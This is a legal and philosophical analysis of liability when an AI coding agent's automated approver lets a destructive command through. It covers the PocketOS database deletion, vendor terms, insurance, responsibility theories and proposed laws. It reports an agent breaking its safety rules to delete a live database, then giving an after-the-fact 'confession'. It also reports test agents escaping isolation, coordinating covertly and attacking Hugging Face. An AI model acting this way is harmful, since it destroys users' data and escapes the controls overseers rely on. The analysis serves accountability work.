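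PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the next day helping rental businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers arrived to collect cars. He also contacted lawyers. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway later recovered the data.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have used a more limited token. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he did not know it could delete volumes. He wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project, but concedes that Railway's process steered users towards a token with more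 access than they needed.

Crane doesn't mention an automated approver or say which permission mode he was using, so the incident is weak evidence of how well approvers work. It is still a good test case for dividing the blame.

Railway had the easiest precaution available. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway extended the delay to that interface within days of the accident. The dashboard's earlier delay shows that the precaution was practical, so a claimant would not need to rely on the later repair. The delay would also have worked without anyone reading a prompt.

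ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reports that Crane was monitoring the agent and could do nothing to stop it. A prompt would have paused the command, and the word "volumeDelete" might have alarmed him. But the prompt might not have helped, because the command identified the volume only by a code, which would not have told him that it held live data.

PocketOS was also at fault. It had left a powerful token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup outside Railway, even though Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. But PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, including one against destructive commands that nobody had requested. Brinsa observes that the agent broke these rules but never exceeded its access.

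Cursor's share of the fault would depend on which mode was on and what the company had promised. Crane quotes a statement in Cursor's documentation that its guardrails can stop actions that would destroy live systems. If PocketOS relied on that statement, PocketOS has some basis for a negligent undertaking claim. The case against Anthropic, which supplied only the model, is less clear.

A court should give little weight to the agent's "confession", in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. A language model generates such an explanation afterwards, and the explanation may not reflect what produced the command. The record of the command, the token and the rules in force is much better evidence.

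Under Yao's framework, the deletion looks like joint planning because it was a misguided step towards finishing the task. That would reduce the user's blame, but PocketOS was also the deployer that left the token where the agent could access it. Both scholarly frameworks deal mainly with the AI system and the people who build and use it, so a court applying them could pay too little attention to Railway, which supplied neither the agent nor its instructions. Ordinary comparative fault works better here because a jury can assign a share of fault to any careless party. If the rental businesses sued, Railway and PocketOS would probably bear the largest shares.

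### The freelancer's client

The developer in the invented case never named the test databases the agent was supposed to delete. Naming them would have taken a couple of minutes and probably prevented the loss, so a court would easily find the developer careless.

The client's case against the vendor is harder. If the client complains only that auto mode removed the prompt, the claim will probably fail on causation. The client would do better to argue, as in a product liability claim, that the vendor should have made the deletion recoverable. The vendor would blame the client for the missing backup and for giving the developer a login with too much access.

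The table shows how a jury might divide the $200,000 if the client overcomes the rule on pure economic loss. The percentages are only illustrations.

| Facts | Developer | Vendor | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, vague request, no backup | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Same, but the developer had turned off all permission checks | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Same as the first row, but the developer had named the test databases | 20% | 60% | 20% |

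The client would recover $160,000 in each case. In the first case, the developer would owe $100,000 and the vendor $60,000. The client might recover more by suing the developer for breach of contract, since US courts generally don't reduce contract damages for comparative fault.

A freelancer may not have $100,000. In a state where each defendant owes only its own share, the client would collect $60,000 from the vendor and little else. In California, the client could demand the full $160,000 from the vendor, which would have to pursue the freelancer for the other $100,000.

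## Can a vendor pass the loss on through its terms or to insurers?

If the freelance developer pays $20 a month for Claude Code, Anthropic's terms cap its liability to the developer for the deleted database at $120. The client never accepted those terms, so the cap doesn't apply to the client's claim against Anthropic. But the developer promised to reimburse Anthropic for claims that arise from using the service, so the developer could end up paying part of what the client recovers.

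Courts may refuse to enforce some of the terms that a vendor uses to pass on the loss. Insurance could cover the remaining loss, but many freelancers have no insurance, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related losses.

### What the vendors' terms provide

According to Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*, consumer terms govern Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and commercial terms govern it on the Team and Enterprise plans and through the API. A freelancer who uses a Pro subscription for paid work is therefore on the consumer terms.

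Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions", meaning whatever the service does on their behalf based on their input. Anthropic provides the service "as is", without any promise about its quality. It rejects liability for all kinds of damages, including for negligence, and caps the amount it would owe if a court found it liable anyway.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave the customer to decide where human review is appropriate. They exclude damages for lost profits and lost data, and cap other damages. The cap also applies if Anthropic sues the customer. For previews and beta features, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set a lower cap of $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. Auto mode was a research preview when Team customers first tried it in March, so the lower cap probably applied to them.

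OpenAI has similar consumer terms, with a separate version for people in Europe. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also include a section on agents, which ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists as new in its *OpenAI Service Terms* record. The section makes users responsible for what agents do and buy for them. Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing the agent's actions.

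The third vendor is Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The product became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), but the contracts still name Anysphere.

| Terms | Date | Most the vendor will pay the user | Claims the user must reimburse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | 8 October 2025 | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Any that arise from using the service or from its actions |
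| Anthropic, commercial | 17 June 2025 | Twelve months' fees | Those related to the customer's inputs or data, or to prohibited uses |
| OpenAI, consumer | 1 January 2026 | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Any that arise from use, but only if the user is a business |
| Anysphere, individual | In force on 21 October 2026 | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Those caused by misuse, breach of the terms or infringing inputs |

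ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* gives the date for Anthropic's commercial terms, and its *Cursor Terms of Service* gives the date for Anysphere's. The OpenAI row summarises OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). OpenAI's business customers can recover at most a year's payments, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

The vendors also promise some reimbursement to business customers, but only for intellectual property claims. Anthropic, for example, will defend a paying business customer in court if an agent copies someone's code, but not if the agent deletes someone's database.

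The contracts differ on where disputes are decided. Consumers must sue Anthropic in San Francisco, while its business customers must use arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case. OpenAI requires consumers to arbitrate individually unless they opt out within 30 days, but lets them use small claims courts. For the consumer with the $1,500 trip, a local small claims court is much more practical than a lawsuit in San Francisco.

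### Do the terms cover automated approval?

Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms and OpenAI's consumer and service terms assign responsibility for the agent's actions, but none of them mentions approval by the vendor's own program.

The terms also fit poorly with how an approver works. Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on actions "without independently confirming their accuracy", but in auto mode a command runs before the user has had any chance to confirm it. OpenAI asks users to review actions while offering a feature that reviews them in the user's place. A user could argue that a vendor can't sell a feature that does the checking for them and then blame them for not checking. The vendor would answer that the user could have left the feature off. That answer is stronger for OpenAI because its approver is opt-in.

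OpenAI's new section on agents also doesn't mention Codex. It covers "dots and related agentic features", and the separate Codex section deals only with software licences. A Codex user could therefore dispute whether the section on agents applies to them.

Anysphere's *Terms of Service* come closest to addressing the issue. They say that a user who enables a feature that runs code "without manual review or confirmation" accepts all the risks, expressly including data loss. A check by a model is not manual review, so the clause probably covers Cursor's approver. But it depends on the user "enabling" the feature. If a vendor copied the clause for an approver that was already on, users could reply that they had never enabled anything.

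Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, its contract for businesses, contains the same clause. It also includes a promise, missing from the other contracts here, that the service will perform substantially as its documentation describes. If PocketOS was on the business agreement, that promise would have helped the company, whose founder quoted Cursor's documentation on guardrails. Anysphere would respond by pointing to the clause on automatic execution.

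The contracts also affect whether a vendor could owe users the duties of a human agent. According to Loyal Agents, an index of AI vendors' terms, Anthropic's consumer terms have no clause that expressly denies an agency relationship. A user could therefore still argue that Anthropic owes those duties, though the disclaimers suggest that it never meant to take them on.

### When US courts enforce the terms

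People can agree to online terms without reading them. In *Berman v Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit required reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and an action that clearly shows agreement. It refused to enforce terms mentioned in tiny grey print near a website's "continue" button. A vendor that makes new customers tick a box beside a visible link to its terms will usually meet this test.

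Updates to terms are harder to enforce. In 2007 the same court held that a telephone customer was not bound by new terms that the company had merely posted on its website, because customers have no duty to keep checking for changes. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users. If it added the section on agents without that notice, an existing user would have a good argument that the section doesn't bind them.

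Courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. In California, whose law governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's US terms, the user must show both an unfair process, such as a take-it-or-leave-it contract, and an unfairly one-sided result. If one is especially unfair, the user can show less unfairness in the other. A low liability cap on a $20 subscription is not obviously unfair, since the vendor could hardly insure every customer's business at that price. The cap looks less fair when the same contract makes the user's liability unlimited.

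A vendor is much less able to limit its liability for physical injuries. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a clause that excludes compensation for injuries from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable. The presumption doesn't apply to commercial losses, and courts disagree about when software counts as goods.

Gross negligence also limits what a vendor's terms can exclude. In *City of Santa Barbara v Superior Court* (2007), a girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city-run summer camp after her mother had signed a release. California's Supreme Court held that the release could not cover gross negligence. Gross negligence would be hard to prove against a vendor whose approver outperformed people in testing, but easier if the vendor had left a serious fault in place after learning of it.

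Businesses get less help, because US courts usually enforce a liability cap between two companies. Courts often treat freelancers as businesses too, even though probably only a large customer can negotiate a higher cap.

### Stricter limits in Europe

Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that a consumer had no chance to negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including limits on liability for death or injury, inappropriate limits on the consumer's rights when the seller performs badly, and some compulsory arbitration clauses.

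An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, and national courts must generally strike it out instead of rewriting it. A vendor that sets its liability cap too low therefore risks losing the cap entirely. The new product liability directive also prevents vendors from using their terms to avoid liability to the people it protects.

Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's perspective and raised concerns about how they handle responsibility and liability. Anthropic's UK terms show the difference consumer law can make, since the UK's consumer law is similar to the EU's. Under them, the company accepts liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and for other foreseeable losses up to six months' fees or £100. Users can sue in their local courts.

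The UK version also prohibits business use and excludes business losses. A British freelancer who uses a Pro plan for client work would be breaking the contract and would be unlikely to recover lost income under it.

The 1993 directive doesn't protect businesses, but some countries do. German courts, for example, review standard terms between companies and often reject limits on liability for gross negligence. Anthropic's commercial terms specify Irish law for European customers, so a German company on the Team plan may not get this protection.

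### Why the terms don't bind the client

A contract generally binds only the people who made it. Anthropic's terms cap its liability "to you", meaning the user, not the client. If the client can prove negligence and overcome the rule on pure economic loss, it can claim Anthropic's full share of the damage.

An indemnity, a promise to reimburse someone for a loss, can then move the cost back to the user. The consumer terms require the user to cover Anthropic's liabilities and legal fees from any claim related to their use of the service. Anthropic would still pay the client, but the developer would have to reimburse Anthropic.

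Anthropic might not be able to enforce the user's promise to indemnify it. California courts usually require clear wording before they make one party pay for another's active negligence, and this indemnity doesn't mention negligence by Anthropic. A court could also find it unconscionable to make a $20 subscriber insure a large company against its own mistakes. Even if a court enforced the indemnity, Anthropic could recover only what the user is able to pay.

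The commercial indemnity is narrower but still risky for the customer. It covers claims "related to" the customer's inputs, and Anthropic could argue that a vague instruction to delete unused databases is such an input. The liability cap that protects the customer elsewhere in the contract doesn't apply to indemnities.

### What insurance covers

Liability insurance pays claims against the policyholder up to a limit, and usually the cost of defending them. Small businesses often start with general liability insurance, which covers injuries and damage to tangible property. Under the standard US form, electronic data is not tangible property, so such a policy would not have paid for the client's database even before insurers began to worry about AI.

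In January 2026 Verisk, the company that drafts the standard form, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The clauses matter most when an agent causes physical damage, for example by switching off a warehouse's refrigeration.

The developer would need professional liability insurance, which pays when a mistake in someone's work costs a client money. Exclusions are appearing in these policies too. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG told the paper it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. Berkley's wording is the most worrying for a freelancer because it was written for professional policies, among others, and excludes claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, which would leave a developer who uses an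 agent every day with little cover.

Insurers fear many losses at once more than a single large one, and a faulty update to an approver could cause the same mistake for thousands of customers at once. This risk makes it hard for vendors to buy enough cover. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower.

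Other insurers have begun to sell cover designed for AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a Toronto company, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. That policy may not cover every mistake an approver makes. If the insurer expects the approver to miss 11% of dangerous commands and it misses 11%, it has performed as expected, even though any one of those misses could be disastrous for someone. A buyer would need a policy that covers individual mistakes.

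The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, combines insurance with a safety standard for agents called AIUC-1. The standard calls for companies to restrict unsafe tool calls and have outsiders test those restrictions. A company could use approval software as part of its evidence that it meets the standard, but it could also use logins with limited permissions or deletions that can be undone.

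Approval settings can also affect whether an ordinary policy pays. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had wrongly claimed to use multi-factor authentication throughout its systems. The two sides agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed. A web agency might tell its insurer that a person approves every change to a live system. That statement could become false if a vendor later changes the default approval setting. The agency should then correct its answer at renewal, or sooner if the policy requires it.

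### Who pays for the deleted database?

Under the split of fault in the earlier example, a client that sues both would get $100,000 from the developer and $60,000 from Anthropic. If Anthropic could enforce its indemnity, the developer would owe the whole $160,000 plus Anthropic's legal fees.

The client might instead sue only the developer, for breach of contract, and recover the full $200,000. The developer could then seek a contribution from Anthropic, but this time the cap applies. Six months of fees at $20 a month comes to $120, so the developer would bear the remaining $199,880. Even on a $200-a-month plan, the cap would be only $1,200. Anthropic's share therefore depends heavily on whether the client sues it directly.

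No general rule requires the freelance developer to carry insurance, although some proposals would make it compulsory for certain AI systems. An uninsured developer may be unable to pay, which would leave the client with much of the loss. The client's cyber policy might pay to restore the data if it covers accidents as well as attacks. The insurer could then take over the client's claims against the developer or Anthropic.

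The developer's cheapest protection is a liability cap in their contract with the client, perhaps equal to the fee for the job. A court would probably enforce it for the same reason it enforces Anthropic's cap. The client would then have much more reason to sue the vendor.

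## Who is morally responsible when nobody made the decision?

A court or an insurer can settle who pays for the deleted database without settling who did wrong. The developer never decided to delete it, and nobody at Anthropic knew the database existed. The agent proposed the command and the approval software allowed it, but few philosophers think today's programs can deserve blame.

If the developer consented to the approver's decisions, much of the responsibility would be theirs. That depends on what consent requires.

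### What makes a yes count

Consent changes what other people may do. Surgery, for example, is usually assault if the patient hasn't consented. Medical ethicists have worked out the conditions for consent in the most detail. Patients must have the relevant information, understand it, and choose without coercion or manipulation. They must also do something that expresses the choice, such as signing a form or holding out an arm for a needle.

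The developer who typed a special flag in March to switch on auto mode met these conditions fairly well. A developer who starts under the new default is free to refuse, since one keystroke restores the prompts, but has done nothing to express a choice. Users vary more in their information and understanding. Patients can consent to an anaesthetic without knowing how it works, but they need to know that it carries a small risk of death. Similarly, users can consent to auto mode without knowing how the classifier works, but they need to know that it sometimes lets destructive commands through and that nobody will ask them first.

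### A proxy the user did not choose

People can consent through someone else. For example, a patient can name a sister to make decisions if complications arise during an operation. Her consent counts because the patient chose her, and her job is to decide as the patient would.

When an approver is on by default, the vendor chooses the user's proxy and writes most of its instructions. The vendor also benefits when the proxy approves an action, because fewer interruptions make the product more attractive. In medicine, a doctor who recommends an operation should not also accept it on the patient's behalf. California generally bars the doctor in charge of a patient's care from acting as the patient's proxy, unless the two are related or work together.

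The comparison is a little unfair to vendors, which lose customers if their agents destroy things. Anthropic's approver also blocks dangerous commands far more often than people do. A proxy appointed by a hospital might likewise turn down more bad operations than patients would. That would make the proxy a useful safety check, but the proxy's approval would still not be the patient's consent.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on a theory that helps to separate the two kinds of proxy. Under this theory, people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it was their own. Someone who knowingly settles a question by tossing a coin has adopted that process and can't blame it for the result, whereas someone influenced by brainwashing or "strong nudging" has reason to disown the process.

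A user who picks "Yes, and switch to auto mode" is like the person with the coin. Making auto mode the default, with a notice and an easy way to turn it off, is a mild nudge, but a user who missed the notice hasn't adopted the approver. But someone who has worked in auto mode for months, and has seen what it blocks and allows, has arguably adopted the approver by continuing to use it.

### "The user would have agreed"

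A vendor might argue that most users would have said yes if it had asked them. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient who would want to live.

Hypothetical consent gives the doctor a good reason to operate, but the patient has not decided anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The doctor also can't rely on hypothetical consent when the patient is awake and able to answer.

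A vendor has to start new users in some mode, and it makes sense to pick the one most of them would choose if they understood the options. This hypothetical consent can justify a protective default, but it doesn't mean the user chose what the approver then allows. The vendor also could have asked the user, unlike a doctor in an emergency who can't ask the patient.

The argument also applies only to the general arrangement of having an approver. The developer might well have agreed to that, but would never have agreed to delete the client's live database. Anthropic's tester study suggests that the developer would probably have clicked "yes" at a prompt, but someone who clicks without realising which database will be deleted has not knowingly agreed to the deletion. The likelihood that the developer would have clicked "yes" may therefore defeat a negligence claim, but it is not evidence of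 even hypothetical consent.

### Did anyone have enough control?

If the user didn't make the decision, perhaps nobody did. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act on them. With ordinary products, the instructions transfer control from the maker to the user. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

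Matthias thought that machines that keep learning after they are sold disrupt this arrangement. In one of his examples, an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but it could not have predicted this failure. Matthias concluded that blaming the maker would be unjust, and that society faces a "responsibility gap".

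Nobody at Anthropic could have predicted the deletion of this particular database either. But the company can test each version of its approver before releasing it, and it knows roughly how many dangerous commands get through. Matthias dismissed such figures because knowing that 97% of elevators run almost perfectly doesn't establish who is responsible when one fails. He was right about the single failure, but a vendor also chooses an error rate for all its users. Anthropic can be held responsible for that choice because it had control over it and knowingly accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions.

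Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. In his view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but he owes the family an acknowledgement and an account of what happened, and dismissing it as bad luck would insult them.

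Kiener's account fits the database case better than Matthias's. The developer had a duty to protect the client's data, and a vendor that supplies a safety check has a duty to guard against the harms the check is meant to stop. Both contributed to the loss. But Kiener admits that having many responsible people is hard to handle in practice, since each can wait for someone else to take responsibility.

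### Moral crumple zones

People often blame the person closest to a failure, even when that person had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading.

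In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic braking that came with the car. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so the blame was at least partly deserved.

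The freelance developer is an obvious candidate for a crumple zone, having signed the contract with the client and supplied the login. Anthropic's terms make users responsible for all the agent's actions. The company also advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, so their role is like that of the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the crew to take over a plane they had mostly monitored. The pilots at least heard alarms, whereas in auto mode nothing alerts the user when the approver wrongly allows a command.

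But permission prompts create crumple zones too. A user who accepts a hundred harmless commands and then a disastrous one seems to have made the decision, however little they understood. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians couldn't see that it had malfunctioned, and the manufacturer got the blame. A user in auto mode is in a similar position. Removing the prompts could therefore make blame fairer, as long as the vendor doesn't use its terms to shift it back onto the user.

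Elish objects to leaving responsibility with the pilot after most of the control has moved elsewhere. She does not oppose automation, and she accepts that it has made flying much safer.

### The problem of many hands

Many people contribute to a wrongful approval. Some trained the model, others wrote the approver's policy or decided how cautious the approver should be, and someone made it the default. The developer wrote the request, and the client issued the login. When many people shape a decision, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), where he described it among government officials.

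The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996. She identified three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues revisit her argument for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

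Machine learning makes the excuse about bugs more plausible because even a good model makes errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. As long as it performs that well, its developers can describe every wrong diagnosis as expected. A vendor could use its approver's published miss rate in the same way. Publishing the rate is honest and useful, but the client still wouldn't know why the vendor had no further safeguard for live databases.

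Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects another common excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it excuses one person, it excuses everyone who could have taken their place, and then nobody is responsible. An approver's vendor can make a similar argument, that the user would have allowed the command anyway. A court may accept that argument when it decides whether a missing prompt caused the loss, but it is much weaker as a moral excuse because the vendor's program did allow the command.

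Thompson also holds executives responsible for a particular mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. He would look for the people who had the knowledge and power to fix a flawed process but didn't. To prevent future failures, he would make named people responsible for monitoring the process and changing it or recommending changes.

Those people need to be knowledgeable and independent, and Thompson recognises that the two can conflict. A vendor's engineers know the approver best, but they work for a company that wants fewer interruptions. The outside firms that tested auto mode were more independent, but Anthropic had commissioned them.

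*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap is really a problem of many hands or of collective responsibility. That seems right for approvers. The deletion resulted from ordinary human choices about wording, access, thresholds and defaults, each of which people can examine.

### Who was really in control?

A person can be present at a decision without controlling it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account of "meaningful human control" for autonomous weapons, where critics worried that an operator might do no more than press a button when a light comes on. They propose two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

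A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background failed this condition. It gave the right answers in testing, but it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

Anthropic's approver met only part of this condition in the database case. It responded to the developer's request, but it never received the most important fact, that the database was live. In Yang and colleagues' tests, approvers tracked the user's wishes much better when the user had stated the limits. A user who clicks yes out of habit also fails the condition, because they approve the command whatever it is.

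The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and realises that others may fairly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it, while commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

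A default-on approver could easily produce the same split. The vendor's engineers know the miss rates, but the vendor's terms make the user responsible. The user may accept that responsibility while assuming a built-in safety check would never let the agent delete a live database. The vendor can fix this by accepting responsibility for the approver's mistakes, or by making sure users understand the approver's limits before they rely on it, which a line of text with a link does little to ensure.

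### Does the user answer for the whole chain?

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) puts more responsibility on the user. He applies Promise Theory, a framework he originally developed for software that manages computer networks. It treats both people and programs as independent actors that can make promises only about their own behaviour. Under what Burgess calls the Downstream Principle, whoever receives a service is responsible for relying on it, because they can accept it, refuse it or look for another.

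Burgess holds that an agent is responsible for acting on its language model's recommendations, however bad they are, and that the user is ultimately responsible for choosing to rely on the whole chain of services. Users who accept a tool's terms also take on responsibility for using it safely, though Burgess notes that people often accept them with little thought.

He is right that users make a real choice when they hand a task to an agent, and nobody forced the developer to use one on a client's server. But the argument depends on the user's freedom to refuse, and an approver that is on by default gives the user no chance to refuse individual actions. Choosing to use the agent doesn't count as choosing every action the software later approves.

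Burgess also holds that the agent must shield the user from harm and clean up any mess that affects third parties, and that its owner is ultimately responsible for it. A program can't pay for a lost database, so a person or company has to take on this duty. It's unclear whether the "owner" of a rented agent is the vendor or the developer. If Burgess is right that no one can make promises on another's behalf, the approver's "allow" can't be a promise by the user.

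### Who takes over the duty to check?

The vendor's best moral argument is that habitual clicking was never real oversight. If a company knows that people approve most dangerous commands, keeping the prompts mainly protects the company, which can say that the user clicked "yes". *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) uses the term "active responsibility" for the duty to promote shared goals and values, which includes preventing harm from the systems one designs or uses. A vendor that replaces a failing check with a better one does what that duty requires.

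This is a convincing defence of offering an approver, and a fairly good one of making it the default, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the harm that remains. A passenger who takes the wheel from a tired driver probably makes the journey safer, but now has to watch the road. If the passenger runs a red light, it's no excuse that the tired driver would have done the same.

A vendor that removes a person's chance to refuse actions takes on that person's duty to check each one with reasonable care. The user keeps the other duties, just as the car's owner remains responsible for its brakes. The developer still had to give clear instructions and limit the agent's access. The comparison understates the user's responsibility in one respect, because a user can go back to Manual mode at any time. Someone who understands the approver's limits and keeps using it for risky work shares the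 duty to check.

The developer owed the client care over every command that ran on the client's server. Users who approved commands without reading them were neglecting this duty, but they still had it. So the vendor can't argue that, because most users weren't checking, there was no duty to take over.

A better objection is that this principle could discourage vendors from improving safety, since a company that left users to approve actions themselves would take on less responsibility than one that tried to protect them. But the principle requires only reasonable care, so a vendor isn't at fault every time its approver misses something. A company that keeps a check it knows is failing also bears some responsibility.

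### Blame, compensation and explanation

People often use "responsible" to mean "liable to pay". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that this overlooks other useful parts of the idea, such as having to answer for what happened. Blame, the duty to compensate and the duty to explain can fall on different parties.

Blame requires fault. The developer deserves some for not naming the test databases. The vendor deserves some if it knew that its approver allowed mistaken deletions and left out an easy safeguard. If both had taken reasonable care, nobody would deserve blame, and that would not be strange. Matthias gives the example of a NASA technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss.

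Someone can owe compensation without being at fault. An insurer pays because it agreed to, and a vendor might owe something because it profits from the approver and can spread the cost of rare mistakes across all its customers. The client can't spread the cost and had no say in whether the approver was on. But the developer also profited by using the agent for paid work, so the argument from profit applies to the developer too.

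What each party must explain depends on what it did and knows. The developer has to explain to the client why the agent had access to a live database. Only the vendor can explain why the approver allowed the deletion. Cooper and colleagues describe accountability as a relationship in which people must justify themselves to those entitled to question them, including the people they have harmed. The client therefore deserves an answer from the vendor, even though it was never the vendor's customer.

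Anthropic may be unable to explain the approval fully if the classifier's fast first stage let the deletion through, because that stage may have recorded only a one-word verdict. But on Kiener's account, answering for a harm doesn't require a detailed reconstruction. Anthropic could still tell the client what information the classifier had, how often it makes this kind of mistake and what the company has changed since. The client needs this information to decide sensibly whether to let the next developer run an agent on its server, even if someone has already paid for the lost data.

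## What new liability rules for agents have been proposed?

Existing law gives the client with the deleted database no sure way to recover its loss from the vendor. Members of the US Congress have introduced bills that would change who pays when an agent causes harm, and legal scholars have suggested other rules. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

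Most of this year's bills respond to agents that broke into other people's computers. But when approval software makes a mistake, the agent usually has a valid login and the software's approval. Several of the bills would therefore do little for the client, even if they sound strict.

### The Hugging Face attack

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that a swarm of AI agents had hacked into part of its live infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own, copies of advanced models it was testing that had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of a follow-up investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, more than 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them carried out the attack.

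OpenAI both built and ran these agents, so nobody could blame a customer. Software that approves an agent's actions raises the harder problem of dividing responsibility between the company that built the agent and the person who used it.

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on such attacks on 30 September. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, compared agents to other products and said that if one causes serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that this put him at odds with much of his party. Most of the other Republicans on the panel stressed competition with China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that the hearing also addressed how to protect government systems from the next attack.

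### Is existing law enough?

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits under existing law than write new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional hearing in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, agrees. The administration has also asked for promises. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed a statement of safety values that President Trump called "morally binding".

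There is a reasonable case for waiting before passing new liability laws. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, and that the FTC and state tort law already offer ways to hold AI companies accountable. Courts have adapted negligence law to cars, aircraft and software without a new statute for each.

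Bessent's sentence goes further than current law, which makes creators liable for what they build only if someone can prove carelessness or a defect, and often only if the loss goes beyond money. Making them liable for everything their systems do would require either a statute or a bold court. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the administration's approach to lead to conflicts over who pays.

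In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main US hacking law requires intent. An agent has none that a court would recognise, and its developer may not have intended it to hack anything. If the developer also took reasonable care, the victim can't win a negligence claim either.

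Weil's point about intent matters little in the case of the deleted database, because the client can sue for negligence without proving that anyone meant harm. But his point about careful defendants applies, because the client would bear the loss if neither the vendor nor the freelance developer had been careless.

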